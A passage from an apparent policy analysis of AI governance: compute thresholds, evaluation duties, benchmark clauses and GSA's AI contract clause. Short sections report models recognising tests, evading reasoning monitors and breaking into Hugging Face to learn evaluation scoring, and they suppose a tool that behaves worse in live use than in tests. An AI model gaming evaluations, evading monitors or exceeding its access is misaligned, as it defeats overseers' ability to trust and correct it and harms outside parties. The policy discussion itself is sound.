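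The number also determines only who owes a duty, and the duty itself is often defined as loosely as red teaming was. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, states that the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could describe its approach by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit. It must then follow its own framework, so how much the law constrains it depends on how much it promised. New York's amended act is somewhat stricter in requiring a description "in detail", but it lacks the first version's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

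### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments the model reads, and then by six. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

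6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The result is nearly ten times the EU threshold and 4% below the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to notify the Commission or contest the presumption, but would have no duties under California's SB 53 for this model. The formula is only an approximation, and if it understates the true figure by 5%, the model is over 10^26.

Suppose the developer then uses another 10% as much compute for later training, for instance to teach the model to reason through problems. That adds 9.6 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 1.056 × 10^26. SB 53 counts later training, so the model is now a frontier model under that law. Under a definition that counted only the original run, it would stay below the threshold however much later training it received. The 2023 order was unclear on whether later training counted, so a developer could have argued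 either way.

If a different company does the extra 10%, the finished model seems to qualify, because SB 53 counts the original run as well. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. The first company stopped at 9.6 × 10^25 and the other used only a tenth of that, so on a natural reading neither is a frontier developer and nobody has to report on the model. This matters mostly for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

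Many large models also activate only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, training it would take about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under even the EU line. Two models with the same total parameter count on a specification sheet can therefore fall on opposite sides of that line.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two ways to estimate training computation, one from the model's architecture and the other from the hardware. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the worked examples. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations by the formula above. The other has a billion parameters but trained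 for 370,000 hours on an Nvidia chip, which gives 6.5 × 10^23. This implies about 490 trillion operations per second, roughly half the chip's peak rate. The smaller model took almost nine times as much computation, so a limit based on parameters would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

This is easier to check than "a structured testing effort". Two engineers with the same training records should get nearly the same answer, and any remaining disputes are over what to include.

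### Why the number tells less than it did

The argument for counting computation was that, in 2023, using more of it fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Developments since then have weakened that link in at least three ways.

Training methods have become more efficient. Suppose they improve enough each year to halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would then take 1.25 × 10^25 operations three years later. The new model would still exceed the EU threshold but would be far below the American one.

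Models now also use more computation when they answer, and none of it counts as training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses 4 × 10^14 operations for a 500-token reply. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much and may well solve a problem it could not solve before.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The underlying model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. On a hard American mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 39% for its earlier chat model built on the same base, 80% for R1 and 79% for OpenAI's o1, then among the best reasoning models available. That September, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the extra training for R1 took about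 147,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 2.8 million for the underlying model. So around 5% more training, plus longer answers, doubled the score. One competition doesn't measure danger, but a regulator relying only on the threshold would have had no reason to examine R1.

Distillation weakens the link further, because a small model can acquire much of what a large one learned without repeating its training. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to help companies protect their best technology against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a competitor uses another company's model to train its own.

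The laws treat distilled models very differently. If a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations and a student with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of its output, the student's own training would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations. At $2.50 per chip-hour and 400 trillion useful operations per second, that costs about $11 million, so New York's first version would have covered the student. California's definition, which New York now shares, almost certainly doesn't, because the student is a new model and the text doesn't mention distillation. The Commission's guidelines, as Technology's Legal Edge summarises them, add the computation behind the original model, which would bring the student's total to just over 2 × 10^26. By adopting California's definition, New York gave up its provision for distillation but gained the rule on later training, and developers gained a single definition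 for two states.

The threshold can also cover too many models. By April 2026, tens of models were on course to pass the EU threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), a report for the news service MLex. If that many ordinary commercial models pass the threshold, it no longer marks the frontier. This is also some evidence that developers haven't kept their training just below 10^25 to escape the rules, as the minimum-practice theory might predict they would.

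Raising the number would free those models from duties they arguably shouldn't have, but it would also exempt more small, capable models. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law. The legislators knew about this gap and accepted it to avoid burdening small companies.

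One alternative is to measure the dangerous ability directly. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, requires several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model", and there is no computation threshold. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing.

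A test like this would have caught a small model with unusual hacking skills, which a count of operations misses. But the developer can't check the result for itself, has to train the model before anyone can test it, and learns nothing about biological risks. These defects are tolerable under a voluntary scheme, but a secret threshold would be hard to defend if a company could be fined for misjudging its position.

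### Who can change the number

The drafters of the EU law expected the threshold to become outdated. Under Article 51(3), the Commission is to amend it by delegated act. Such an act changes specified details of a law without a new statute, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way.

In July 2025, before the duties began to apply, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known advocates of AI regulation, also supported revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission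 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 still listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, which presumably help identify models that the threshold misses. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to any update.

The Commission had therefore gone more than eight months after public reports of the problem without using a power it already held. This is close to lock-in. People agreed that the 10^25 threshold was out of date, but they disagreed about what should replace it, because some governments wanted fewer companies covered while other people worried about small, capable models. The Commission also had a legitimate reason to hesitate, because a company halfway through a training run wants to know which rules will apply when it ends.

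California's computation figure is slower to change because the legislature must pass an amendment. SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body reset the figure from 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. The bill also set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model. An early version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. To address the opposition's concerns, the legislature replaced that power with a yearly report containing recommendations, according to the committee's analysis of SB 53.

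The first of these reports is due by 1 January 2027. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology asked for public comments by 1 June 2026. As of August, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, showed no filing. The review was under way but had not changed the definition.

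The law gives the department partly conflicting instructions about what to recommend. It must aim for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is the loose idea that the number replaced. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations is simple and easy to apply before training, but it follows the frontier less well. A test of abilities follows the frontier better, but it is more complicated and harder to apply before training, and outsiders can't verify the result if the test is classified. The department must also take federal thresholds into account, so the National Security Agency's secret test may complicate its work.

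New York's new office for frontier AI must report every year from January 2028 and may recommend changes to the law. It can also make rules to implement the act, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so the office probably could not replace it by rule.

### "Frontier" without a number

Defence purchasing documents use "frontier" with no threshold. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with four American developers, each worth up to $200 million. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025), in *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*, quote the stated purpose of speeding up the adoption of "advanced AI capabilities". The announcement's title called the sellers "frontier AI companies". The House Armed Services Committee then adopted an amendment titled "Department of Defense Frontier-AI Contract Awards", which asked the Pentagon for a briefing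 on the scope and objectives of the deals. In both titles, "frontier" describes the industry and has no more legal content than "leading".

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, directs agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to national security staff without delay. They had 120 days to update their purchasing procedures so they could quickly take on "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The White House defined eleven terms for the memorandum, including reliability, robustness and controllability, but not "frontier" or "most advanced".

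For this purpose a number would probably make things worse. The government wants its staff to have access to the same models as the public, and the best publicly available model changes several times a year, so a relative term stays current without an amendment. With a floor of 10^26 operations, agencies would have had to ignore a model like R1, however good it was, and could have met the instruction with a large, mediocre one.

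The gap doesn't weaken the memorandum's safety provisions either. Its requirement that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt, so a supplier gains nothing by arguing that its model isn't at the frontier. Congress also avoided the word "frontier" when deciding which Pentagon systems need a formal assessment. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that Congress's definition of a "major" system depends on the system having at least 500 users a year.

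Leaving the term undefined could still harm companies commercially. If officials never define "most advanced", a company that loses a contract will find it hard to show that they chose wrongly, and firms that already have the label will find it easier to keep. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, one of which is the rapid supply of the most advanced frontier models. Although the duty falls on agencies, an official might argue that a company frustrated this policy by holding back its newest model for further safety testing, and the company would have no definition to cite in reply. That reading is a stretch, and agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, but a supplier with a large contract might not want to risk losing it.

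The danger would be greater if a later contract clause required special testing for "frontier models" and relied on the memorandum to define the term. The drafter would then have to choose among a count of operations, a test of abilities and a list of named models. A list is the easiest to check when the parties sign, but it would also be the first to go out of date, because new models appear several times a year.

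## Evaluation: duties to test without an agreed measure

Laws on frontier models use a threshold to decide which developers have duties. Purchasing rules more often require someone to evaluate the system an agency wants to use, which means measuring its abilities, failures or risks. The evaluator may run a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method), ask experts to probe the system, or try it out at work. Official texts use "evaluation" for all of these, and most require a test without specifying what result is good enough.

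### Who tests, and against what

OMB's March 2024 memorandum M-24-10 set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to carry out "adequate testing" to ensure that the AI would work in its real setting. Someone in the agency who had not been directly involved in developing the system then had to review the results. If the tests didn't show that the AI would bring its expected benefits and that its risks were sufficiently reduced, the agency "should not" use it. OMB did not define "adequate" or "sufficiently".

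Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), applies to "high-impact" AI. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, this means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that agencies must test such systems before deployment in a way that simulates expected real-world outcomes. If a system isn't performing "at an appropriate level", which OMB again left the agency to define, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies.

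An agency often can't see a supplier's code, model or data, and in that case both memoranda let it query the system and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results back. This sets a fairly low minimum. An agency buying a tool to sort disability claims could send the supplier 50 old claims, receive a spreadsheet showing that the tool sorted 46 correctly, and file it. The supplier would have run the test on claims it had already seen, and nobody would have decided whether 46 was enough. An agency with its own statisticians could do much better under the same wording.

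In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft meant to improve testing methods. The draft came from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It covers tests that a computer can run and score, and explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but also hoped it would inform purchasing decisions. The guidance is voluntary and sets no passing level. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST had not released a final version by early December.

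The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter commit to "state-of-the-art" evaluations of four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. Each developer defines in advance, in measurable terms, which levels of risk it will accept.

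| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | The agency, or the supplier using the agency's data | The agency, or the supplier using the agency's data | Anyone who runs a benchmark | The developer and, with exceptions, outsiders |
| What they measure | Performance in the real setting | Expected real-world outcomes | Mainly a model's capabilities | Abilities, tendencies and effects linked to four risks |
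| Passing level | None; testing must be "adequate" | None; performance must be "appropriate" | None | The developer sets it in advance |
| Who sees the result | The agency and its reviewer; OMB on request | The agency and its reviewer; OMB on request | Whoever the evaluator chooses | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |

Leaving the levels unset is understandable because no single figure would suit every use. Under the European approach, a developer chooses its own limit but must write it down before knowing the result, and a regulator can compare it with what other companies promised. The "state-of-the-art" requirement also becomes stricter as methods improve. Under the American memoranda, an agency could decide what was "appropriate" after seeing the score.

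International guidance doesn't give buyers a passing level. In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on automated evaluation (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). That guidance, NAAIMES (2026), covers how to run tests but not how to interpret the results. It also excludes red-team testing and tests of AI agents.

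### Section 1533

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the defence authorization act that became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to create a team, under the department's chief AI officer, to write a "standardized assessment framework" for AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, rules for documenting development, test procedures, compliance with ethical principles, methods and time periods for validating models, and security requirements. It must also let the Pentagon reuse assessments by other agencies. The team may add anything else it thinks appropriate.

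Congress listed the topics and left the team to decide what each one covers. The law doesn't set a minimum score or require the Pentagon to stop using a system that does badly. Elsewhere, the act gives the intelligence agencies a similar instruction. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, quotes a requirement for testing standards that evaluate nine qualities, including "appropriateness" and "trustworthiness".

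The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which published Basumallik and colleagues' commentary on the act, criticised section 1533 for leaving important terms undefined. The team must create "governance structures" and set assessment levels by "ultimate use case-based risk", but Congress defined neither phrase. LawAI thought Congress could at least have listed the elements to consider, but conceded that it had some reason to avoid performance thresholds, because figures in a statute may soon be out of date and are hard to change. The training-compute thresholds for frontier models support that point.

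The term "artificial intelligence model" is also undefined. The framework applies to models, but the duty to carry out assessments applies to "major artificial intelligence systems", and a single model may be part of dozens of systems. The wording seems to allow the Pentagon either to test the model once and count the result for all of them, or to test each system with its own data, instructions and users. The second approach would cost far more and find faults that the first would miss.

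Congress defined a major system by criteria that must all be met. The system must be connected to, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. It must support military operations or other departmental functions, and at least 500 people in the department must use it each year. Systems used only for research or testing don't count. The user count is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to the harm a system could do. A personnel chatbot with 600 occasional users could qualify, while a targeting tool with 40 analysts would not, even if lives depended on it. LawAI made the same point about powerful systems available to only a few people.

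The timetable is slow for such a fast-moving technology. The Pentagon had to create the team by 1 June 2026 and must finish the framework by 1 June 2027. It then has until 1 January 2028 to finish assessing every major system. NSPM-11's deadline for faster purchasing procedures passed in early October 2026, about eight months before the framework is due. Officials may therefore have chosen a procedure for buying models before anyone has decided how to assess them. LawAI found it unclear whether the two efforts would be coordinated.

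Supporters see the section as an improvement. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group ARI, argued that oversight of military AI "can't be ad hoc" and welcomed the mandatory assessments. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, had found that the Pentagon lacked standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks. It proposed requiring suppliers to take part in mission-specific benchmarking before the Pentagon awards a contract. Section 1533 would allow the team to adopt that proposal but doesn't require it, and the law imposes no duty on suppliers.

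Whether the team met its first deadline is unclear, because the law requires the Pentagon to brief only the congressional defence committees. Other evidence on the department's capacity is discouraging. The office responsible for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. By then the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's own principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO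 Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten hand-picked projects can't represent all 378 uses, but the team will depend on offices like these to assess every major system in seven months.

### What "at least 90%" leaves open

Suppose the agency buying the claims tool does write a passing level into its contract, and requires the tool to sort "at least 90%" of claims correctly. The supplier tests it on 100 claims, and it gets 90 right. If the claims are a random sample of those the tool will meet, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is:

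√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 84% to 96%. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate for scores near 100%, gives 83% to 94%. The result is therefore compatible with a tool that gets one claim in six wrong.

A worse tool can also pass by luck. One that is right 85% of the time would score 90 or more on about 10% of such tests. If the supplier may draw five fresh samples and report the best score, the tool's chance of passing rises to 41%. The contract doesn't fix the number of claims either, so the supplier could test just ten, and the 85% tool would get nine or ten right more than half the time. The wording can also hurt an honest supplier, because a tool that is right exactly 90% of the time, as the contract requires, would fail the 100-claim test on about 42% of attempts.

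A confidence rule limits the chance of passing by luck by requiring a score that a tool whose true rate is exactly 90% would reach less than 5% of the time. This raises the pass mark to 96 out of 100 claims, or about 916 out of 1,000.

| Claims tested | Correct answers needed | Chance that an 85% tool passes | Chance that a 95% tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 54% | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 10% | 99% |
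| 100, with the confidence rule | 96 | Under 0.1% | 44% |
| 1,000, with the confidence rule | 916 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

With only 100 claims, the bad tool fails under the confidence rule, but a good one also fails more often than not. Testing on a thousand claims solves both problems but requires finding a thousand claims with known correct answers. The clause therefore needs to specify the sample size, how the parties draw the sample, how many attempts the supplier gets and what confidence the buyer wants, because "at least 90%" alone leaves all of these to the supplier.

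The AI 800-2 draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. NIST went further in a companion report, AI 800-3, addressed to buyers as well as evaluators. It used results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to distinguish accuracy on the test items from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent, which evaluators often confuse. A clause requiring "90% on the attached test set" covers only accuracy on the test items. The sampling error described above then no longer applies, leaving only the model's variation between runs, but the clause guarantees nothing about accuracy on next year's claims.

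Accuracy may also be the wrong measure to require. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and scored them on twelve measures, such as whether a model gave the same result twice and whether it could tell when it was likely to fail. Accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability had barely improved. The researchers called their findings preliminary, and the models are now old. The distinction still matters to the benefits agency, because staff can check one type of claim by hand if the tool always fails on that type, but would have to check every claim if its failures were unpredictable. The accuracy score would also be the same whether the ten errors were misspelt names or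 wrongly refused pensions.

### When the contract names a benchmark

A buyer could avoid drafting all this by citing an established benchmark. For software, the obvious choice in 2025 would have been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests that the project's own programmers wrote. OpenAI had hired developers in 2024 to screen out unfair problems, so it was checked more carefully than most benchmarks.

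In February 2026 OpenAI said that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as the research group Epoch AI reported in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Seeing problems in training inflates scores and faulty tests lower them, so the two errors could partly cancel out in the total and be hard to notice.

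Faulty tests and memorised solutions are worse together in a contract than either is alone. A four-year agreement from 2025 might require a coding assistant to score at least 92% on a benchmark of 500 problems, 50 of which have tests that reject correct work. A model that solved every problem correctly in its own way could then score 90% and fail, while a model that had memorised the projects' published solutions could score 100%. Every later edition of the assistant would have to reach the same score, so the supplier would have a contractual reason to prefer the model that had memorised the solutions. The agency could ask to substitute a newer benchmark, but it would usually have to offer the supplier something in return.

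Government guidance already covers part of this problem. Under a federal AI policy published by the ACLU (2025), buyers should check that suppliers haven't trained their systems on the test data. NIST's August 2026 draft on designing evaluations for a particular use, AI 200-2, contains a broader warning. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that it cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Writing a benchmark into a contract makes it a target because suppliers then have a financial reason to meet it.

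One remedy is to keep the test secret. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy protects against memorised answers, but it makes faulty items harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the problems and tests were public. A supplier that fails a secret test can't check the answer key, so a fair contract clause would let an independent expert inspect disputed items.

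Another remedy is for the contract to specify how the parties will choose a test instead of naming one. It might let the agency pick new unpublished test items each year, subject to a minimum number and a confidence rule. One version of the General Services Administration's AI clause gave the government the right to run its own benchmarks. Such terms work only if the agency has people who can choose good tests. NIST has agreed to help GSA evaluate AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use AI models. Smaller agencies may therefore not have to build that expertise themselves.

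Agencies may also rely on tests from industry. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). CAISSI is the new name of the NIST centre. Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, so an agency that put DualChem in a contract would be relying on a company whose customers include developers it tests. The contract would still specify a test with a stated purpose, which the phrase "appropriate evaluation" doesn't do.

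Even a general reference to NIST's guidance can be ambiguous. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the agency's next evaluation draft, which deals with uplift, meaning how much a system helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The draft belongs to a new series, SP 2400, and its title refers to "SI", apparently for superintelligence, where the January draft referred to AI. A contract signed in spring that required testing "in line with NIST's AI evaluation guidance" would leave the parties to argue over which draft it meant.

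### Models that recognise the test

Even fresh, secret and correctly marked items measure only how a model behaves during the test. Recent models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, reports more signs of this than the previous model showed. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

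A model that notices it is being tested may still behave as it would in live use, but the buyer can no longer assume so. Suppose the claims tool asks applicants for missing documents in 98% of test cases, where it recognises the format, but in only 80% of live cases, refusing the rest because that is quicker. It would still satisfy a clause that requires 95% "in testing". Running ten thousand test cases would measure the tool's behaviour in tests more precisely without showing how it behaves in live use.

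Models may also interfere with the scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This was an extreme case, with many agents working together on hacking tasks. Still, a contract that pays for a score should state what happens if the system obtained it by gaining access to the marking scheme, because a clause that requires only a result of 90% doesn't rule that out.

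The EU code addresses test recognition most directly. Developers who sign it must try to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by hiding what it can do. They must therefore look for the problem, although researchers have no dependable way to rule it out. The American memoranda rely more on checks after deployment, since M-25-21 requires agencies to keep monitoring high-impact AI. For the claims tool, staff could recheck 200 randomly chosen live decisions every month and apply the 90% requirement to those as well. The tool would have no artificial scenario to recognise, and the supplier couldn't choose the cases.

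This kind of monitoring takes staff time as long as the system is in use, and agencies may not plan for it. EconoTimes reported that in GAO's survey of ten Pentagon projects, three respondents weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output.

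## The US General Services Administration's AI contract clause: three texts in 2026

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to cover testing, human oversight and political neutrality in a single contract clause for AI. It released clause 552.239-7001 as a draft on 6 March, rewrote it on 17 June and issued the final text on 28 September. The final text became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The drafts didn't bind anyone, so GSA could correct vague wording without reopening contracts. It corrected some of the wording within weeks but seems to have left other parts unchanged, including how the clause handles human oversight.

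GSA first planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large group of master contracts, through a "refresh", which updates the standard terms for every supplier on the schedule. In its notice, GSA gave companies until 3 April to comment and told them not to expect a formal response. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. The draft gave agencies a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose".

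After strong objections from industry, GSA deferred the clause to a later refresh and then published a new draft, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The official notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August. GSA also held a listening session on 14 July.

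The final text appeared in an update to GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), a memo that lists the agency's class deviations. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

| | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final text, effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
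| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", including AI the contractor uses to do the work | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data; contractors' internal tools are generally exempt |
| Human oversight | A "means" of oversight, with summaries of steps, routing explanations and source links as the minimum | Suppliers must still disclose intermediate steps | No reported change |
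| Evaluation rights | The government may run its own undisclosed benchmarks at any time | The same, but it must disclose its methods if it ends a contract because of them | The government may run its own assessments, and may suspend use at any time |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | "Commercial efforts" to follow two listed principles | The supplier "must ensure" that the model follows them | List removed; "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

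### What counts as buying AI

The March draft could have covered a translation firm that used an AI tool to prepare a manual for an agency. In June GSA narrowed the clause to cover large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, only when they process government data. It exempted LLMs embedded in a "common commercial product", such as a word processor, and LLMs whose role was "incidental" to the main purchase.

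Neither exemption had a clear test. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, asked in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) when a product becomes "common" and proposed exempting commercial products generally. ACT, which represents small technology companies, instead warned in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that ChatGPT might be common enough to be exempt, while a specialised medical model from a small firm would have to comply.

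GSA addressed the problem ACT raised but rejected the Coalition's solution. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause covers chatbots, agents and LLM-enabled document tools whenever the LLM is "a material feature" and government data passes through it. A word processor with a built-in writing assistant would probably be covered. A consultancy that drafts a report with a chatbot on its own computers is not covered, even if its staff paste government documents into the chatbot, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. "Material" also has borderline cases, but an official can at least examine what the LLM does in the product, whereas deciding whether a product is "common" would have required a judgment about the whole market.

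### Human oversight as a set of summaries

GSA's March draft required the supplier to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". In practice, this meant that an AI working in several steps had to summarise its intermediate actions and decision points. The AI also had to explain any model routing, which means choosing among several models to answer a request, such as a cheap one for easy questions. When it looked something up, it had to describe how and provide direct links and relevant excerpts.

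Everything on this list concerns traceability. The list doesn't include a way to halt the system mid-task or reverse a decision, and the draft didn't require the supplier to show that an official could detect an error. A supplier that delivered the summaries, routing explanations and links could reasonably argue that it had provided human oversight. The government could suspend the whole system under another paragraph, but that would be a drastic response to one bad answer.

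Suppose a benefits clerk handles 80 claims in an eight-hour day. The AI recommends refusing a claim and summarises its steps: it retrieved a payslip, compared the income with the limit and found the income too high. The summary describes the steps correctly, but the AI mistook a monthly wage for a weekly one, and the clerk can't detect the mistake without opening the payslip. At ten minutes per claim, checking the documents for all 80 would take more than 13 hours.

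The summary might even make matters worse, because a clerk who sees an orderly explanation may trust a recommendation that she would have questioned without one. The AI model that writes the summary may also leave out the step that mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at evading monitors in some tests is another reason not to treat a model's account of its work as a reliable record.

The source links are the most useful part of the list because the clerk can compare the answer with something the model didn't write. The routing explanation probably helps her least. It might help a technician find out why quality fell last Tuesday, but it would hardly help a clerk judge whether a claimant's income was too high.

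The June draft still required suppliers to disclose intermediate steps. The Coalition objected that many contractors only resell or integrate someone else's model and can't compel the developer to reveal how the model works. This objection is fair, but it doesn't address whether an official could use the information to catch a mistake.

The final clause doesn't seem to address the risk of false security. Will described about a dozen changes from the June draft, and none concerned human oversight. A full comparison of the texts would be stronger evidence, but GSA said it didn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison.

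The drafts also restricted oversight by the supplier's staff. In March GSA asked for "eyes off" procedures that let the supplier's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. The June draft called for automated processing "without human content review" during normal operations. The Coalition asked whether this would prohibit review for safety, abuse or quality.

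An agency has good reason to keep strangers from reading its staff's questions, but reading samples of real conversations is one way a supplier can find out that people are misusing its model or that the model has started to give bad advice. The final clause gives hosting, support, security and maintenance providers access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, as Will reported. That would probably let a security team investigate a suspected attack, but it is less clear whether a supplier may read 100 random conversations a week to look for unsafe answers.

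### A test with no published pass mark

The GSA's March draft gave the government the right to run its own automated benchmarks on a supplier's AI at any time. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. The supplier had to provide the tools for running them, but the government did not have to reveal the questions or the method. If an agency ended the contract for cause because the AI didn't comply with the unbiased AI principles, the supplier had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap.

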